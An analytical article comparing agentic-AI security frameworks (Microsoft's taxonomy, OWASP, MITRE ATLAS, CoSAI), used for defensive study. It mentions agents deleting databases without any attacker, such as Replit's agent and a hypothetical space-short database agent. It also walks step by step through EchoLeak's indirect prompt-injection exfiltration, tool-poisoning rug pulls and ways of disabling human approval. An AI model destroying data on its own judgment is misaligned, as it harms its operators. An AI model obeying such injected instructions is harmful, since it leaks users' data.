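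The announcement of version 2.0 doesn't mention OWASP, although two of the additions closely resemble ASI01 and ASI04, which OWASP had published six months earlier. Pete Bryan, who led the work on version 1.0, and Daniel Jones, a security researcher on the Red Team, sat on OWASP's expert review board, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Members of the Red Team also helped review the Top 10 before publication, so they would have known OWASP's categories well by the time version 2.0 came out. But both groups were watching the same attacks and could have reached similar names independently.

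Microsoft uses OWASP's codes when it addresses customers. Its article on the Top 10 explains how Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, deals with the ten risks. The article calls them "failure modes" but doesn't connect them to the Red Team's taxonomy. A customer who reads the product guidance and then commissions a test based on version 2.0 of the taxonomy will have to match OWASP's risks to the taxonomy's failure modes.

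### EchoLeak in Microsoft's terms

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, is a case of cross-domain prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues wrote before the disclosure and so don't classify it, but they give a very similar example of such an injection, in which a stored document causes an agent to send files to an attacker.

Version 1.0 also has a separate list of effects. Its best match is "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's. Copilot's user asked for a summary, and the theft took place during that task.

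Microsoft's new goal hijacking category probably fits EchoLeak less well than prompt injection does, even though OWASP files EchoLeak under goal hijack. Microsoft uses the category for attacks that redirect the agent's final goal, and EchoLeak seems to add a second task more than it replaces the first. Microsoft's incorrect permissions category doesn't fit either, since Copilot had no more access than its user.

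Recording the failure and the effect separately avoids some of the problems with single labels. A security team that reads "prompt injection, leading to action abuse" learns both how the attacker got in and what the agent then did.

### Harm without an attacker

OWASP's lists are mostly about attacks, but T7 (misaligned behaviour) and ASI10 (rogue agents) also cover harm that no attacker caused. The closest match among Microsoft's eleven safety failures is an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety or other systems. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a database agent that is running out of space and deletes all existing entries to make room for new ones.

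A few of the other safety failures, such as hallucinations (T5) and poor accountability (T8), roughly match OWASP threats. Most of the rest fall well outside OWASP's subject. For example, a scheduling agent might favour staff in the United States and leave colleagues elsewhere with worse working hours. A company might hand its bookkeeping to an agent, lose access to the agent and find that nobody remembers how to produce the accounts. These problems matter to whoever is responsible for the agent, but a security team is unlikely to look for them or have the authority to fix them.

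Incident data suggest that failures without an attacker deserve a good deal of attention. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022 and separates real harm from demonstrations. It codes EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas the Replit agent that deleted a database caused an actual loss. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm followed in 81 of these, and 34 of the 81 involved no attacker.

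Those numbers show that a test made up only of attacks would leave out a large share of the known harm. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases, has this limitation because every case depends on an attacker's instruction. The registry numbers don't measure how often agents fail, since the registry contains only events that someone disclosed and the researchers found.

Version 2.0 does little to correct the imbalance, since all seven additions describe attacks or information that helps attackers. Because a red team's job is to imitate an adversary, this focus is expected, and a year of the team's findings is weak evidence about accidents.

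### How distinct the Top 10 entries are

Kumar and colleagues also assigned Top 10 codes to the 451 records within the list's scope. They made 964 assignments, an average of 2.14 per record, and gave 350 records (78%) more than one code.

Some of this overlap is harmless. An attack that begins with a poisoned tool, steals a credential and ends by running hostile code should have an ASI category for each stage. In other cases, more than one definition covers the same event. Under the registry's rules, EchoLeak appears to qualify as both goal hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02). ASI10 is even broader because it covers harmful behaviour outside the agent's intended function, which a successful ASI01 attack often produces.

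The coding method may also have raised the total. The researchers kept the codes a curator had already assigned and used rules to add more. For 175 records, the codes came from rules alone. A second person checked every record and its existing labels but could see the first person's choices. The registry therefore can't show whether two analysts working separately would pick the same codes, which would test more directly how distinct the categories are. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

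Each record lists one primary code first, followed by any others. Security teams that need a single label for their reports could do the same, as long as they search all the codes when looking for similar incidents. If they searched only the primary codes for tool misuse, they could miss every tool misuse case that an analyst had filed first as a goal hijack.

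## MITRE ATLAS and CoSAI: attacker techniques and design controls

In ATLAS, MITRE breaks each attack into steps and gives every step its own entry, which avoids some of the problems of giving the whole attack a single label. A security team can then look for the step where it could have stopped the attacker. CoSAI's members instead write advice for people who build and run agents, and much of that advice applies whichever method an attacker chooses.

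### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes defences, called mitigations, and case studies that show how techniques were combined in particular attacks.

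MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from sending it queries to holding a full copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation for an attack, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

Those two tactics reflect the catalogue's origins. In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and others published its forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes a typical case from that year. Microsoft's red team queried an internal model, which allocated cloud resources, until they could build a working copy. They then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques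 and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

Agents became a major subject in ATLAS only in September 2025, with version 5.0.0. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques adapted from the company's AI Agents Attack Matrix. They include poisoning an agent's memory, finding out which tools it has, and sending data out through one of those tools. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists one more addition, a form of prompt injection triggered by a later event. MITRE also renamed the LLM Plugin Compromise technique AI Agent Tool Invocation.

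The catalogue has grown quickly since then. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a certification body, gives the same totals but calls all 170 "techniques", and also lists 35 mitigations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes monthly and that 16 organisations, including Microsoft, contributed to the latest phase of work. The July release, version 2026.07, is larger than May's, so the totals depend on which release is counted.

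### How strong the evidence is

Each ATLAS technique has one of three maturity labels. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

All three labels appear under AI Agent Tool Poisoning, which MITRE divided into sub-techniques in July 2026. Hiding instructions in a tool's description is labelled Demonstrated, and returning deceptive results while the tool runs is labelled only Feasible. Hiding harmful behaviour in the tool's code is labelled Realized, because an attacker did this with an email tool that posed as a product of Postmark, an email delivery service. The attacker first published harmless versions, waited until the tool had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released an update that sent the attacker copies of users' outgoing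 emails.

OWASP's threat list has no such labels, which would help a team with a limited budget decide what to test first. But the labels record only the strongest evidence that an attack is possible, not how often attackers use it, so a technique used once by one attacker and a technique criminals use every day are both labeled Realized.

MITRE gives case studies a separate label, either "incident" or "exercise". It classifies the attack on Amazon's Q assistant as an incident, although a syntax error stopped the planted code from working. EchoLeak is an exercise because researchers at Aim Security discovered it and there is no evidence that anyone else exploited it. The Agent Incident Registry makes the same distinction.

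### EchoLeak as a sequence

MITRE added a case study of EchoLeak on 30 June 2026, a year after the vulnerability became public. The steps below are based on comparing the case study's summary with the definitions of ATLAS techniques, so they may differ in places from MITRE's own list.

1. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to someone in the target organisation. The closest technique is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.
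2. Copilot retrieves the email while working on an ordinary request and follows the instructions. This is LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect.
3. Copilot searches the data its user can see and puts sensitive material into its response. This is Data from AI Services.
4. The user's software automatically contacts an address the attacker controls, and the request carries the data out. The best match is LLM Response Rendering, in which displaying a response is enough to leak its contents.

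Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, one of the techniques from Zenity, fits the last step poorly because Copilot didn't have to use an email tool or edit a document to send anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the attack relied on images that load automatically, and that it also got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its removal of suspicious links.

Requiring confirmation for every outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak, since no email went out. One ATLAS mitigation restricts an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered its input, which could have interrupted the search in step 3. In another case study, however, a researcher got around a similar restriction in Google's Gemini by planting instructions that took effect one turn later in the conversation.

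### Where ATLAS and OWASP diverge

*Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 still refers readers to ATLAS for general threats to AI systems and treats agents as its own subject. That division was already out of date when OWASP published the document in December 2025, because ATLAS had added agent techniques three months earlier.

The two now overlap heavily but divide the ground differently. The matches in this table are unofficial.

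| OWASP threat | Related ATLAS techniques | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with sub-techniques for memory and for a conversation thread | ATLAS separates lasting memory from one thread |
| T2 Tool misuse | Exfiltration, data destruction and credential harvesting through an agent's tools | ATLAS divides misuse by what the attacker gains |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | Tool poisoning; Rug Pull; Reputation Inflation | ATLAS separates winning users' trust from the attack that follows |
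| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | None | ATLAS techniques need an attacker |
| No dedicated entry | Discover AI Agent Configuration | The attacker learns what tools and data the agent has |
| No dedicated entry | AI Agent Clickbait | A web page lures an agent that operates a browser |

The last two rows address gaps that also appeared in the comparison with Microsoft. ATLAS had an entry for discovering an agent's tools nine months before Microsoft added its category for disclosing them. The Clickbait entry partly covers the other gap, which is attacks on agents that work through a screen.

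ATLAS also has a large gap because it covers only adversaries' techniques. No adversary was involved when Replit's agent deleted a database, so a team that relied on ATLAS alone could investigate such an event thoroughly and still have no category for it.

ATLAS also covers attacks that use AI as a tool against someone else's computer. In one case study, intruders used OpenAI's API as a hidden channel for sending commands to a machine they had already compromised. Most attacks of this kind fall outside OWASP's lists, which concern risks to the organisation that runs the agent.

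OWASP's official crosswalk includes ATLAS, but MITRE's links to OWASP are much looser. MITRE cites OWASP pages as further reading for tool poisoning, memory protection, red teaming and limits on resource use. ATLAS entries have a field for the matching ATT&CK number, which software could follow automatically, but none for OWASP's T-numbers or ASI codes, so a person would have to work out those matches.

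### Zenity's several roles

Some of the resemblance between the two catalogues comes from shared contributors. Zenity helped write the first group of agent techniques in ATLAS, and some of its employees contribute to OWASP's documents on agents. Michael Bargury, a Zenity co-founder, sits on OWASP's expert review board. Zenity's researchers also appear in ATLAS case studies, including a 2024 exercise in which they made Copilot give a user an attacker's bank details.

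Zenity contributed five more techniques to the first ATLAS update of 2026, including AI Agent Clickbait and the theft of credentials through an agent's tools. In the same article, the company tells security managers that buyers increasingly ask whether a vendor's products detect ATLAS techniques. Zenity therefore helps write a list that customers may use to judge its own products.

Zenity's conflict of interest doesn't make the techniques wrong. The company knows the subject because it attacks agents professionally, and outside researchers have demonstrated several of the same methods. The conflict is more likely to affect which techniques are added early. A vendor will naturally propose the attacks it has studied and can detect, and problems that nobody sells a product for may be added later.

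### CoSAI's three principles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards body. One of its four workstreams deals with secure design for agents. In July 2025 CoSAI (2025) published three principles.

The principle that agents should be *human-governed and accountable* means that a company limits an agent's authority and agrees in advance what the model's maker, the agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it are each responsible for. *Bounded and resilient* means giving an agent only the data, tools and computing power its purpose requires, and deciding beforehand how it should fail, for instance by stopping or falling back to a few predictable functions. *Transparent and verifiable* means checking where components came from and keeping tamper-proof logs of the agent's inputs, plans, tool use and messages.

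EchoLeak is a good test of CoSAI's principles, because they don't mention it. Narrower access would have helped most, since Copilot could reach everything its user could, far more than it needed to summarise one thread. CoSAI also advises companies to control which outside addresses an agent can contact. Microsoft already had such a control, but Reddy and Gujral found that the attack went through a Microsoft Teams service that the rules allowed. The principle was right, but the list of permitted addresses was too broad, a kind of mistake that general principles can't prevent.

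Logs would have helped investigators afterwards and might have exposed the theft if someone had been watching for unusual requests. Governance would have helped least during the attack, because a request for a summary is too routine to trigger a review.

CoSAI has since published more specific guidance, including a paper on MCP security in January 2026 and one on agents' identity and access in April (CoSAI, 2026). The MCP paper reportedly sorts nearly 40 threats into 12 categories, which is far more detail than OWASP gives in T16. A second version is in progress. A separate group has developed the CoSAI Risk Map, a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems generally.

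Neither the article introducing the principles nor CoSAI's review of its second year matches any of this work to OWASP, ATLAS or MAESTRO entries. However, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have joined CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee, and Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services links CoSAI's board with OWASP's expert review board. These ties give the groups a chance to coordinate, but there is no evidence so far that they share categories.

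### How far to rely on human approval

CoSAI warns that relying heavily on human approval slows agents down and tires reviewers, until the safeguard becomes "security theater". It recommends fixed limits on what an agent may do, with human review only for high-risk or unusual actions.

OWASP reaches much the same position by considering an attack, T10, in which someone deliberately floods reviewers. Its countermeasures include automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on the serious ones. The main difference is that CoSAI expects reviewers to tire even without an attack.

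MITRE's entry on human approval recommends it as a mitigation, with more review for actions that have greater consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little review, while the most consequential may need approval from several people in different organisations. The entry mentions the burden of extra approvals but not the danger that reviewers stop paying attention.

Sending reviewers fewer approval requests won't solve the whole problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that reduce a risky operation to a harmless-sounding phrase. A reviewer who agrees to "Update customer record" may be authorising a direct change to a live database. The paper also describes systems that carry out an action if nobody responds in time. An attacker can submit a request on a Friday and wait for the time limit to pass.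 Refusing by default would prevent this and has few drawbacks.

Attackers can also switch off human approval. The code planted in Amazon Q would have started an agent with its confirmations disabled, and in an ATLAS case study on OpenClaw, researchers disabled them by changing the agent's settings. Microsoft's Red Team exploited bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure. The setting that turns approval on needs to be stored where the agent can't change it.

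User approval can still stop some attacks. In an exercise against the coding assistant Cursor, the assistant asked its user for approval before running the attacker's command, so an attentive user could have refused. In EchoLeak, the user had no chance to refuse, because they had asked for something harmless and never saw the request that sent the data out.

### A score for sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 security frameworks cover multi-agent systems. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest at 65.3%, while ATLAS scored 52.8%. But they judged that OWASP gives direct guidance on only 14.5% of the threats, and ATLAS on 9.8%.

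The scoring explains how both sets of figures can be true. Each framework received one of three scores for each of 193 threats. The percentages fit a scale from 1 to 3, with coverage equal to total points divided by the maximum of 579. They can't fit a scale from 0 to 2, because OWASP would then get two points for each of the 28 threats with direct guidance and at most one for each of the other 165, for a maximum of 221 out of 386, or 57%. On the 1-to-3 scale, a framework with no guidance on any threat would still score 33.3%.

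The rest of the breakdown follows from the published percentages.

| | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with direct guidance (3 points) | 28 | 19 |
| Threats with the middle score (2 points) | 129 | 75 |
| Threats with the lowest score (1 point) | 36 | 99 |
| Published coverage | 65.3% | 52.8% |
| Coverage if the lowest score counted as zero | 47.9% | 29.3% |

The last row is a fairer summary. OWASP still leads, by a wider margin, but neither framework gets halfway.

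The same distinction probably explains the abstract's claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat. The claim makes sense if "majority" means direct guidance on more than half of a category's threats. If coverage meant the same thing as in the 65.3%, the claim would be false, because an overall average can't be higher than the average in every category.

The list of threats is a bigger weakness. The researchers compiled a technical description of agent systems that ran to thousands of pages, and used a generative AI model to search it for dangers. This produced about 1,700 threats, which they organised into the 193. In the abstract, they mention validation by "domain experts", but in the method they describe an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. Some entries also overlap. One covers tools that run unnoticed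 behind suggestions and chat messages, and two later ones cover suggestions and chat messages separately, so a framework could lose points more than once for the same omission.

The list also puts ATLAS at a disadvantage. It came from prompts for threats that differ from those already known for single models, and it includes some that exist only in theory. MITRE wants evidence that a technique works before adding it to ATLAS, so a low score partly reflects that rule. ATLAS has also had several monthly releases since the study came out in March 2026.

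The ranking is little help in choosing among the frameworks compared here. The introduction names OWASP's initiative, ATLAS, two documents from the US standards institute NIST, the ATFAA-SHIELD framework and a US Defense Department toolkit, but not MAESTRO, CoSAI's work or Microsoft's taxonomy. The Defense Department toolkit scored higher than OWASP on guidance for developing and operating agents, and OWASP led on design. A team with an agent already in service may care more about the scores for development and operation than about the overall ranking.
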